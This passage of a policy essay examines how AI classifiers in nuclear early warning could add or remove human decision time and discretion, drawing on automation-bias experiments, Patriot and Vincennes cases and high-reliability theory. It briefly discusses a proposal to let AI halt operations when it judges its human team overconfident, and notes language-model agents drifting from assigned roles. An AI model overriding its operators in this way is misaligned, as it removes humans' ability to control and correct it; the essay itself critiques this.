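Scott Sagan argued that backups can fail alongside the parts they protect and can also change how people behave. When American officials wanted more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make those facilities less secure. He contrasted the usual engineering case for redundancy with normal accident theory and identified three ways redundancy could backfire.

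*With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the designer and psychologist Don Norman, gives examples of three ways that added safeguards can fail. The first is shared failure, as when damage to one part of a DC-10 airliner's fuselage cut all three hydraulic lines, leaving no working backup. The second is shirking, in which each person checks less carefully because others are also checking. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's *Genesis* spacecraft before it crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down. The third is overcompensation, or taking more risks because a system seems safer, as when drivers with seat belts go faster.

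Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned the strength of the effect. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) examined Sagan's numerical illustration of shirking, in which a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the force does best with two guards, at 84 percent, and is useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard multiplied the others' effectiveness by 0.85. The force's effectiveness then peaked at about 92 percent with five guards and declined slowly as more were added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rose to almost 100 percent and stayed there.

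No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn also pointed out that adding guards could make each guard more effective, because a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. He proposed measuring the effect in exercises. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a security force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation cannot supply the missing measurements.

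The people who operate and build warning software may shirk when they know a second channel exists. An infrared officer who knows that a radar model will check every report might forward a doubtful one, while the radar team assumes that the infrared officer has already examined it. Developers of each channel could also leave a rare fault unfixed because they expect the other channel to catch it. Bunn's criticism applies here as well, since nobody has published measurements of how warning crews behave when they have two learned channels instead of one. A command could collect such measurements by inserting false reports into exercises and varying what the crews know about the backup.

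Overcompensation could make a shared failure much more likely. Suppose commanders are willing to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a double false alarm each hour. If they believe the channels are independent, they can let each one's hourly false-alarm rate rise to 1 in 100, perhaps to catch fainter missiles. But if a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, the true chance is about 1 in 900. The commanders would then get a double false alarm about every five weeks, when they expected one every 14 months.

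## Whether AI removes or adds slack

Two warning channels help only if someone has enough slack, meaning the time to compare them and the discretion to disbelieve them. Time means the minutes between a warning and the last moment when a decision still matters. Discretion means a person's practical ability to doubt a machine, which requires authority, other information and a habit of checking. A machine-learning component may increase one while reducing the other. Software that reports a launch two minutes sooner gives an officer more time, but an officer who has come to trust the software completely won't use that time to check the report.

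### The minutes between launch and landing

Hays works through a hypothetical Russian first strike that follows a long crisis in Europe. An intercontinental attack might give American leaders as little as 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and missiles from submarines might give them "only minutes". Officers would spend that time in a series of conferences. They would assess the warning data in the first, confirm the launch and coordinate a response in the missile attack conference, and oversee the sending of orders in the last.

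Hays does not say how long each step takes, but the false alarms give some idea. In November 1979, according to Defense Secretary Brown, the whole assessment took less than six minutes. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command took 33 minutes to end its alert, longer than the entire warning time in Hays's scenario.

The deadline comes from launch under attack, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. (Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for firing after the first explosions.) A president who wants this option must give the order early enough for the missiles to leave their silos before the enemy's warheads arrive. The flight time of the enemy's missiles therefore sets the deadline, and every minute that officers spend on an earlier step leaves the president one minute less to decide.

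A president who is willing to absorb the attack has no such deadline. Submarines at sea would survive and could fire much later, if someone with authority also survived to give the order. Bombers partly relieve the time pressure because they can take off on a doubtful warning and turn back, whereas nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch. The United States does not publicize which response it would rely on, and Hays describes this ambiguity as deliberate. The ambiguity may strengthen deterrence, but it also requires the warning system to be fast enough for the option with the shortest deadline.

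A simple time budget shows how faster software could help or fail to help. The president's decision time is whatever remains of the flight time:

decision time = flight time − (processing + radar wait + assessment + briefing + sending the order + launching)

All the numbers below are invented.

| Minutes | Without AI | With AI, saved time kept | With AI, saved time absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time of the attacking missiles | 30 | 30 | 27 |
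| Processing satellite data | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting for radar to see the missiles | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Assessing the attack | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Convening the conference and briefing the president | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sending and checking the order | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Launching the missiles | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Left for the decision | 6 | 11 | 6 |

If nothing else changes, the software nearly doubles the president's time. In the last column, the enemy's missile arrives three minutes sooner, officers spend an extra minute on more data, and the staff take another minute to present more options. The president is back to six minutes, even though the software works as promised.

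The budget also limits what software can achieve. Waiting for radar, sending the order and launching take 15 of the 24 minutes in the first column, and faster data analysis barely shortens any of these steps. For a submarine-launched missile with a flight time of 12 minutes, suppose radar sees it after three minutes and the other steps take as long as before. The steps then take 19 minutes without AI and 14 with it, so the missile lands first in either case. Faster analysis cannot create decision time against such an attack, so leaders would have to rely on forces that can survive it.

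### What happens to saved time

Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, makes the strongest case for faster processing in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that recognising a launch faster could "buy back time" lost to faster missiles. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning. People rely more on intuition under time pressure, so a few extra minutes could let a leader reason more deliberately as well as for longer. Hays similarly expects that well-designed AI could make the warning data clearer and leave time for a longer conference with more participants.

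But Hays also warns that automation could leave too little time for real deliberation. Software might suggest a pre-emptive strike faster than political leaders can consider it. Pattern recognition might also pick up ambiguous signals that officers would not have noticed, and set off alerts too early. He recommends that planners put resilience ahead of speed. Some delays are deliberate. Permissive action links, the electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons, add a step before anyone can arm them, and software that shortened this step would remove a safeguard.

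The best available evidence on how armed forces use saved time comes from conventional targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what had once taken hours or days. American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period, and commanders seem to have used much of the saved time to carry out more strikes. Warning officers have no similar reason to process more alarms per hour, so the comparison suggests but doesn't establish a risk in nuclear warning. The Maven case does show that an organization's goals determine how it uses saved time.

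Faster conventional war can also put pressure on nuclear decisions. Horowitz describes a country that fears losing so quickly that its leaders will have no time to think carefully about whether to use nuclear weapons. It might plan to launch on warning or authorize commanders in advance to use the weapons. This could happen without any AI in the nuclear system. It is also the more immediate prospect, since Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, while nuclear applications have lower priority.

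More data can also take up time. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by speeding up escalation, amplifying people's mental blind spots and overwhelming leaders with information. McDermott (2026) likewise expects AI and hypersonic missiles to increase time pressure and misperception. She is concerned about leaders who are overconfident in their own judgement.

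These arguments mix time lost to outside pressure with time lost to a command's own choices. An enemy may build faster missiles whatever the United States does with AI. In the example, a 27-minute flight would leave the president three minutes to decide without the software and six with it. Outside pressure is therefore a reason to want faster processing. The criticism is much stronger when a command uses up the time saved, for instance when planners schedule the president's decision earlier because assessment has become quicker, or when staff add options because they have time to present them.

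Extra minutes also help only if leaders reason well during them. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which several mental biases increased support for nuclear strikes. People opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. A decision-support program that displays such a projection beside each option could therefore influence a leader even if it made no errors. The size of the effect may differ for presidents, who have advisers and far more at stake than members of the public answering a survey.

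### An officer who doubted and crews who trusted

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported missiles on their way from the United States. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Reflected sunlight had caused the false alarm. Petrov later explained that the system showed only five missiles, far fewer than he would have expected in a real first strike, and that ground radar had not confirmed them.

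Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible but hard to establish, because Petrov had no authority to launch anything and his superiors could also have doubted the report. The case is firmer evidence of what an officer needs to exercise discretion. Petrov had an expectation of what an attack would look like, a second source of data, and a few minutes to think. Horowitz worries that a country with a trusted AI warning system might employ fewer watch officers or remove them altogether. It might also keep an officer in Petrov's role who assumes that the system has already evaluated the warning.

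Something close to the second possibility happened in 2003, when the Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the crews' trust in the system back over two decades. Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an anti-missile system built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, in crowded airspace where objects are easier to misidentify. Early studies found the automatic mode unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

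Attitudes changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army came to rely on it while reducing its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper. A specialist on the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

After the first shootdown, commanders tried to add slack by putting the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was meant to allow a second look at each target. Before the second shootdown, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and the system fired at a false missile track. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker then searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for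 the director. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

The standby rule was a pause that a nuclear command might also add, and it failed because the person in charge did not understand what would end it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He is also sceptical of official promises of "positive human control", which in his experience could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but he reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

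Doubt was the safer response in these two cases, but the destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 suggests that it isn't always. Kahn and colleagues say that the Aegis combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Hays cites the same event to warn about automation that leaves people too little time to deliberate. They may both be right, since a hurried crew can reject good information as easily as accept bad information. Human discretion makes a system safer only when people trust the machine about as much as its reliability warrants.

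### Experiments on trust in machines

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. In a 1999 experiment that Horowitz quotes, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Participants without the aid did better, because those who had it made both kinds of error.

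In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, then received advice and could change their answer. People with a little knowledge or experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it, and greater knowledge reduced the bias. The survey took place in 2022, before chatbots became common.

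Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

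| Result | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The first two rows cover only easier rounds in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The third covers only cases where the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

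Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with. Members of the public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, so this difference in skill is less likely to explain the whole gap. The cadets were volunteers earning a small amount of course credit, not officers who had spent months at the same screen.

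The most important result for nuclear warning may be that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. This is sensible if the testing is a good guide to performance. A warning classifier would surely reach its officers with a record of extensive testing, but the tests would have used simulated attacks. Officers who trusted it as much as such a record normally deserves could be overconfident about the events that matter most.

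The experiment did not measure errors of omission, because participants always made their own identification before receiving advice. In a warning center, an officer might see only the events that the software selected. The figures for rejecting correct advice also cannot show how much participants distrusted the AI, since some may just have been confident in their first answer.

Better software will not necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an older classifier gives a false alarm once a week and a new one does so once in five years. An officer on a two-year tour may never see the new one make a mistake. If it does, the officer will have had no practice in overruling it. A command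 can replace some of this lost experience by inserting errors into exercises, although a simulated alarm cannot reproduce the fear that a real one causes.

### Periods of over-trust and under-trust

Horowitz argues that the danger changes as a technology ages. Automation bias is most likely at first, when people expect more of the technology than it can deliver. After disappointments or accidents, people may trust it less than its improved performance warrants, which he calls a trust gap. He compares this to Union generals' preference for muzzle-loading guns during the American Civil War, when better rifles were available. With enough knowledge and experience, people's expectations come to match the technology's performance, which he calls calibration.

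In nuclear warning, officers who trust an immature classifier may pass on a false alarm, while those who distrust a mature one may waste the minutes it saves or ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust might help guard against automation bias in missile detection.

Horowitz's sequence fits most technologies better than this one. Pilots learn how much to trust an autopilot by seeing it succeed and fail under real conditions. Warning officers can learn how often a classifier raises false alarms, but nobody has seen how it handles a nuclear attack. Developers will also replace the model from time to time, and officers' experience with the old version may mislead them about the new one. Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test his account.

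Horowitz argues that a government confident its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate has little to gain from a faster but less reliable AI system, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes has more reason to automate. He therefore expects North Korea, Russia and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted. Russia is weaker than the United States in conventional forces and has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Authoritarian leaders may also want to automate because it removes people who might refuse an order to launch.

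AI could itself weaken a government's confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike. A World Economic Forum article (2018) warned that a surveillance system able to see everything might have this effect on a rival. Horowitz suggests that drones could follow mobile missile launchers and that sensor networks could detect submarines passing through narrow waters. He doubts that either would work well enough soon. A launcher can move in the time it takes to report its position and attack it, and small underwater vehicles have limited power and difficulty communicating. But a government that believes such a system would work might shorten its own decision time, even if the system would fail.

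Some leaders might even want less discretion. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat is easier to believe if the person making it cannot back down, and a leader could deliberately give up slack in this way by handing the response to a machine. Horowitz's other work gives a strong reason to think this would be rare, because leaders generally want to control escalation themselves and avoid limiting their own options.

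### When one side's reaction is the other's warning

The time budget treats the attacker's behaviour as fixed, but in a crisis each country watches how the other reacts. If American bombers start their engines, Russian satellites or intelligence officers may notice, and Russia may take precautions that American sensors then detect. The two warning systems are coupled even without a physical connection, because the output of each becomes an input to the other.

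A small model shows when such an exchange dies out. Suppose that one side raises its readiness by one unit, the other responds with *a* units for every unit it sees, and the first responds to that with *b*. After each full round, the latest increase is *ab* times the one before. If *ab* is less than one, the increases shrink, and the first side's total rise is

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*)

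The total is about 1.3 units when *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and about 5.3 when both are 0.9. Once *ab* reaches one, the increases no longer shrink, and only a decision or a physical limit will stop them.

Speed also matters, independently of how strongly each side reacts. If both sides overreact slightly, with *a* and *b* at 1.1, each round's increase is 1.21 times the last. If people need 20 minutes to observe, confer and respond in each round, three rounds fit into an hour and the increases grow by a factor of about 1.8. If automated systems complete a round in two minutes, 30 rounds fit into the hour and the factor is about 300. Real forces would reach their highest alert level long before the increases grew that much, and automation would bring them there within minutes, before leaders could telephone one another.

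Learned components could affect the strength of each response as well as its speed. Messmer says the difference between peacetime and crisis data is one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. A model trained in peacetime has few examples of dispersed launchers or submarines leaving port together, so it may classify a rival's precautions as highly abnormal and give them a high threat score. A model trained on good records of past alerts and exercises that ended peacefully could instead reduce overreaction, but few such records exist from severe crises.

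Accidents are especially dangerous in a coupled pair because only the country that had the accident knows it was an accident. Kenneth Payne included this asymmetry in simulated nuclear crises between AI models. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the website LessWrong, explains that the model that had an accident knew the escalation was unintended, while its opponent saw only the action. The critique objects that every accident made the crisis worse and that accidents happened only above a nuclear threshold. These rules bias the simulations towards escalation, so they cannot show how often accidents would lead to war. The asymmetry itself is realistic. In June 1980, an American command aircraft took off because of a faulty chip, and a Soviet observer would have seen only the takeoff.

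Horowitz points out that it could be even harder to convince a rival that software was to blame, since nobody can see from outside how much autonomy a system has. He proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that was meant to keep encounters between their ships from escalating. Governments would notify one another about such systems and have a forum for discussing accidents. He expects this to work best in peacetime. In a crisis, a government might doubt a rival's explanation, or withhold one that revealed a weakness in its forces.

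### When AI loosens the coupling

AI loosens the coupling in nuclear warning if the people who have to decide get the minutes it saves in processing. A command could reserve that time in its procedures, for example by requiring officers to use it for another sensor check or a longer conference. Otherwise other tasks will tend to fill it. The benefit also depends on leaders being free to wait. If they believe they must fire before an attack lands, the flight time of the enemy's missiles still sets the deadline, and a change in alert posture may give them far more time than any software could.

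Officers need grounds for disagreeing with the machine as well as permission to do so. They need direct access to raw data, and they need to know which events the software has left off their screens. Training should include wrong alerts, missing alerts and correct alerts that look wrong, since a crew that learns only to distrust the system could repeat the error made on the *Vincennes*. The rules should state clearly what each order will make the machine do, which the Patriot standby rule did not. Commanders should not punish an officer whose reasonable doubt turns out to be mistaken.

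A person should approve any automated change to the readiness of forces that a rival could observe before it takes effect. Approval takes time, and commanders may resist requiring it for bombers, which have to leave their bases quickly to survive. Software could still recommend starting the engines while an officer checks the sensors and decides, as officers did in 1980. A direct line to the rival's command would help only if both sides left enough time to use it.

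A command could test most of this in exercises before and after installing the software. It would record how many minutes remained when the president's stand-in joined the conference, how often officers caught planted errors, and how often they rejected correct warnings. If assessment became three minutes faster but the stand-in had no more time than before, the software would not have added slack.

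## What high-reliability theorists reply

A warning center could preserve slack by running realistic exercises and protecting officers who doubt a machine. Both are standard advice in high-reliability theory, which grew out of fieldwork by three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began in 1984 to study organizations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents. They chose air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two US Navy aircraft carriers.

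### A million settings of the arresting gear

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) accepted much of Perrow's description. Carrier crews work under tight coupling and severe time pressure, and probably nobody in the Navy knows every task involved. Crew members are young, and almost all leave within 40 months. Yet they land aircraft on a moving deck day after day with very few serious errors.

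Constant training is part of the explanation. Because people keep leaving, almost everyone aboard is teaching one job while learning another. The manuals mostly record past mistakes, and crews learn to run the ship as a whole only by doing it at sea. The Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from the pre-deployment training of one carrier the researchers followed. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

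The other part is redundancy, much of which is people checking one another. Cables stop each landing aircraft, and sailors must set the four engines that control the cables to suit the aircraft's weight. Too heavy a setting can tear off the hook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, while up to a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, without losing an aircraft to a recorded setting error.

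That is strong evidence about one task. If the true rate of such losses were above three in a million, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of a record this clean. Nuclear warning has no comparable record. With the same confidence, sixty years without a launch on a false warning rules out only a rate above about 5 percent a year.

The Navy also learned through accidents, and a nuclear command cannot learn to recognize attacks by misjudging some of them. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. These are totals, not rates, and better decks, landing aids and aircraft explain some of the fall. But Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet navy, which was then fitting out a large carrier, to lose lives while it learned.

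### Authority that moves

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but its crew does not run flight operations that way. Officers from many units negotiate the next day's flying and appeal to a superior only when they cannot agree. Events on the flight deck happen too fast for appeals, so even the most junior sailor has the authority and the duty to halt operations on seeing a danger. Superiors may criticize the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for a mistaken halt, and they often publicly praise a correct one.

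La Porte and Paula Consolini turned this into a general account in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991). In routine work, people follow rank and standard procedure. When the tempo rises, authority passes to whoever has the relevant skill, regardless of rank. In an emergency, people switch to rehearsed responses with roles assigned in advance. The ordinary hierarchy returns when the pressure falls.

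High-reliability theorists answer Perrow's dilemma over central control and local discretion by pointing to organizations that, in Williams and Yampolskiy's summary, centralize goals and culture but decentralize decisions. Years of common training give the sailor on the deck the same priorities as the captain, so the sailor can act without waiting for an order and still do what the captain would want.

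The flight deck has two features that make this easier. A sailor can usually see the hazard directly, while a warning officer sees only data about it. The sailor's special power is also limited to stopping flights and doesn't let anyone start an attack. A nuclear command could copy this second feature by letting any watch officer mark an alarm as doubtful, which would not weaken the president's sole authority to order a launch. However, a mistaken delay during a real attack could take away the option of launch under attack, a risk the deck rule usually does not carry. Commanders may therefore hesitate to promise officers that they will never suffer for being wrong.

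### The 1994 exchange

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* treated the two theories as rivals and judged high-reliability theory the weaker. In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published replies, including one that La Porte titled "A Strawman Speaks Up" because he thought Sagan had attacked a position the Berkeley group did not hold. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, reports that La Porte denied the theories were rivals and presented his group's research as a continuation of Perrow's. The group wanted to know why some organizations that ought to fail, by Perrow's account, seldom did.

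Perrow did not accept this reading. He suspected that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. Bourrier's own account gives some grounds for concern about the method, because the group selected organizations that already looked reliable and published little about how it worked. Without a comparison group, it could not show that less reliable organizations lacked the same practices.

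Perrow makes a similar complaint about accident investigations in his encyclopedia article. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, but nobody examines plants that had both conditions and no accident. His own case studies and Sagan's are open to the same objection. Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents about failures, while the Berkeley group mainly observed successful operations, so each side lacked much of the evidence needed to compare the two.

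In his response, *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*, Sagan stressed that politics runs through every organization that manages hazardous technology. The carrier study contains evidence for this. The Navy had shortened a crew's training to save money, and Rochlin and colleagues described the Navy as a "can-do" service that was reluctant to admit until very late that it was unready.

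Neither side gave up its main claim, though both left room for the other. By describing his work as a continuation, La Porte granted that Perrow had identified a real problem. Rochlin had already written in 1993 that the label "high reliability" was unfortunate because it implied a fixed standard, and that "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Perrow later called high-reliability theory only "somewhat competing" with his own and allowed that people might in time find ways to make nuclear power plants highly reliable. Rijpma tried to connect the theories in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability* (1997), and Bourrier counts him among the scholars who consider them complementary.

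The two theories still make different predictions about how much good management can achieve. Suppose a system has ten serious failures in 1,000 years from ordinary mistakes and one from an interaction that nobody could have foreseen. If better training removes 90 percent of the ordinary failures, the total falls from 11 to two. Perrow would expect the unforeseeable failure to remain however much the training improved. A high-reliability theorist would expect crews who practise for surprises to catch some unforeseeable failures too. The historical record cannot settle this, because ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 years with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 years without a failure. Exercises that present crews with unfamiliar combinations of faults could provide some evidence much sooner.

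### From computers to AI

The Berkeley group wrote about computers, not machine learning, and was cautious about them. It asked whether new technology always made operations safer or might disrupt the working practices that safety depended on. On the carriers, sailors with sophisticated radars still logged data in grease pencil, and crews changed a proven method only after some unit had demonstrated a better one in the field. The USS *Carl Vinson* tried to introduce ZOG, a computer system that would have needed almost complete knowledge of how the ship worked. Rochlin and colleagues considered this knowledge nearly impossible to supply. The group also did not assume that military crews were always reliable. In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Rochlin (1990) treated the destruction of the airliner as a failure of control in a complex military system.

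Dietterich, a computer scientist, applies the theory to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argues that people and software in high-risk work must together form a high-reliability organization. He starts from five principles that Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld set out in 1999 and proposes a software counterpart for each. The table uses Weick and Sutcliffe's later name for the fifth principle.

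| Principle | What people do | Dietterich's counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every fault and near miss, and distrust long periods without any | Monitor the software, its operators and their surroundings for anomalies |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people who will interpret the same event differently | Combine diverse models, so that one model's error matters less |
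| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group fully aware of what the system is doing | Build software that operators can understand and predict |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising when something unexpected happens | Let people and software revise plans together |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person with the relevant knowledge decide, and let anyone stop work | Estimate what the software and each operator know, and send problems to the right person |

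Dietterich would also let AI halt operations when it detected complacency or overconfidence in the human team. That could be sensible in a factory, but a warning center has no safe way to halt. If the software misjudged the officers and suspended an assessment, it could leave the command without one during an attack.

Dietterich's advice on where to avoid AI fits nuclear warning better. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thinks a careful organization could handle that by having people check every alarm. He would not use face recognition when a lone officer faces an armed suspect, because the officer could not do those checks. A warning center has enough staff to check alarms, but it might have little time to do so during an attack from nearby submarines.

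In a 2016 report that applied normal accident theory to autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre accepted that good organization could reduce the risk of accidents but not remove it. According to Dietterich, Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) reports that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* disaster. Scharre suggests that only a high-reliability organization could use autonomous weapons safely.

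More recently, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) have applied the theory to groups of AI agents in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, which compares such groups with companies. They call an organizational principle "constructive" if it raises average performance across a set of tasks. An average is a poor guide for nuclear warning, where one failure could outweigh every success. They also note that language-model agents do not always stick to their assigned roles over long exchanges, whereas carrier crews depend on knowing what their colleagues will do.

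*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that it says embodies all five principles. The system implements deference to expertise as a consensus among several model outputs, which would overrule a lone dissenter. This is nearly the reverse of the carrier practice, in which one sailor who sees a danger can overrule everyone else. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) stays closer to the original theory by treating human operators as the part of a system that can adapt without making it less reliable.

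### The checklist in a warning center

*High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that an organization can learn how well it follows the five principles without waiting for a disaster. A nuclear command could do this before installing AI, such as a classifier that scores possible missile launches, that developers update every three months, and that has learned about attacks only from simulations.

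The command could easily arrange constant practice, but it might mislead the crew. If one simulator supplies both the training data and the exercises, the classifier will do well in every drill and the crew will learn to trust it. Rochlin and colleagues thought simulators helped the officers who guide aircraft onto carriers but could not replace experience. Those officers later guide real landings, while warning officers may never see a real attack. A separate team should therefore build the exercises and include attacks unlike those in the training data.

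Frequent updates also make the classifier harder to learn. An officer on a two-year tour would work with eight versions. If it took six weeks to learn how each one behaves, the officer would spend 48 of 104 weeks with unfamiliar software. Carriers cope with rapid crew turnover partly because experienced petty officers and tested procedures preserve knowledge. Rochlin and colleagues also saw caution about new methods on the carriers. Similar caution here would favor fewer updates, each tried out before crews had to rely on it. The command could update the classifier only once a year, but known errors would then go uncorrected for longer.

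Procedures can also outlast their purpose. *Organizing for Reliability* describes a gun drill in which nobody could explain one man's role until a veteran of the First World War recognized that his job had been to hold the horses. Officers who had learned to discount one kind of alert might similarly keep discounting it after an update had made it reliable.

Operators can understand the arresting gear well enough to predict what a wrong setting will do, but they cannot understand a large neural network that well. They can study cases in which it fails, but they need its developers' help to do so. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) examines the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the collision of the USS *McCain* in 2017 and the Kabul evacuation of 2021. He argues that procurement officials and contractors made choices during software development that left users likely to fail. Training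 the users harder would not have undone those choices. Watch officers should help develop the classifier and have the power to refuse an update.

Reporting errors without punishment is partly easier with software, which can't be punished and can log every score. But someone still has to notice that a score was wrong. The command could automatically record each disagreement between an officer and the classifier, including those that had no consequences. Even the carriers kept no record of setting errors that crews corrected in time, though, and nuclear secrecy makes reporting harder still.

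Deference to expertise requires deciding who the expert is. The classifier may well be better than any officer at recognizing forest fires and sun glint, which it has seen thousands of times. A cautious design would hand unfamiliar events to people, as Dietterich proposes. But a real attack might look unfamiliar to a classifier that had seen only simulated ones, and the hardest case would then go to officers who had let the classifier handle most of the others. They could take over only if they had kept practising on raw data. The person who best understood the classifier might also be a contractor's engineer who was off duty when the alarm came, so the command would need such an engineer on every watch.

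Redundancy on an aircraft carrier includes spare staff capacity. Units normally work below their limit so that they can take over another unit's tasks, and most officers can do several jobs. If a command cut staff because the classifier made them seem unnecessary, it would have too few people to do the classifier's work when it was switched off in an emergency. A second classifier could not replace the missing staff if it shared the first one's errors. The command can test whether it has enough people by running full exercises with the classifier disconnected.

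The last item, leaders who put safety first, is harder to define for a nuclear command than for an airline or a power company. A launch on a false alarm would be a disaster, but commanders also consider it a failure if they cannot respond to a real attack. They may sincerely put safety first and still prefer the faster classifier. Their priorities are easier to judge by whether they will delay an update that crews do not yet understand, or pay to keep staff whom the software appears to have replaced. Rochlin and colleagues accepted that in wartime the Navy must sometimes take risks that it would refuse in peacetime. A nuclear crisis would put similar pressure on commanders to install an unfamiliar update or shorten training, when a false alarm would be more dangerous than usual.

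## Nuclear submarines as evidence for high reliability

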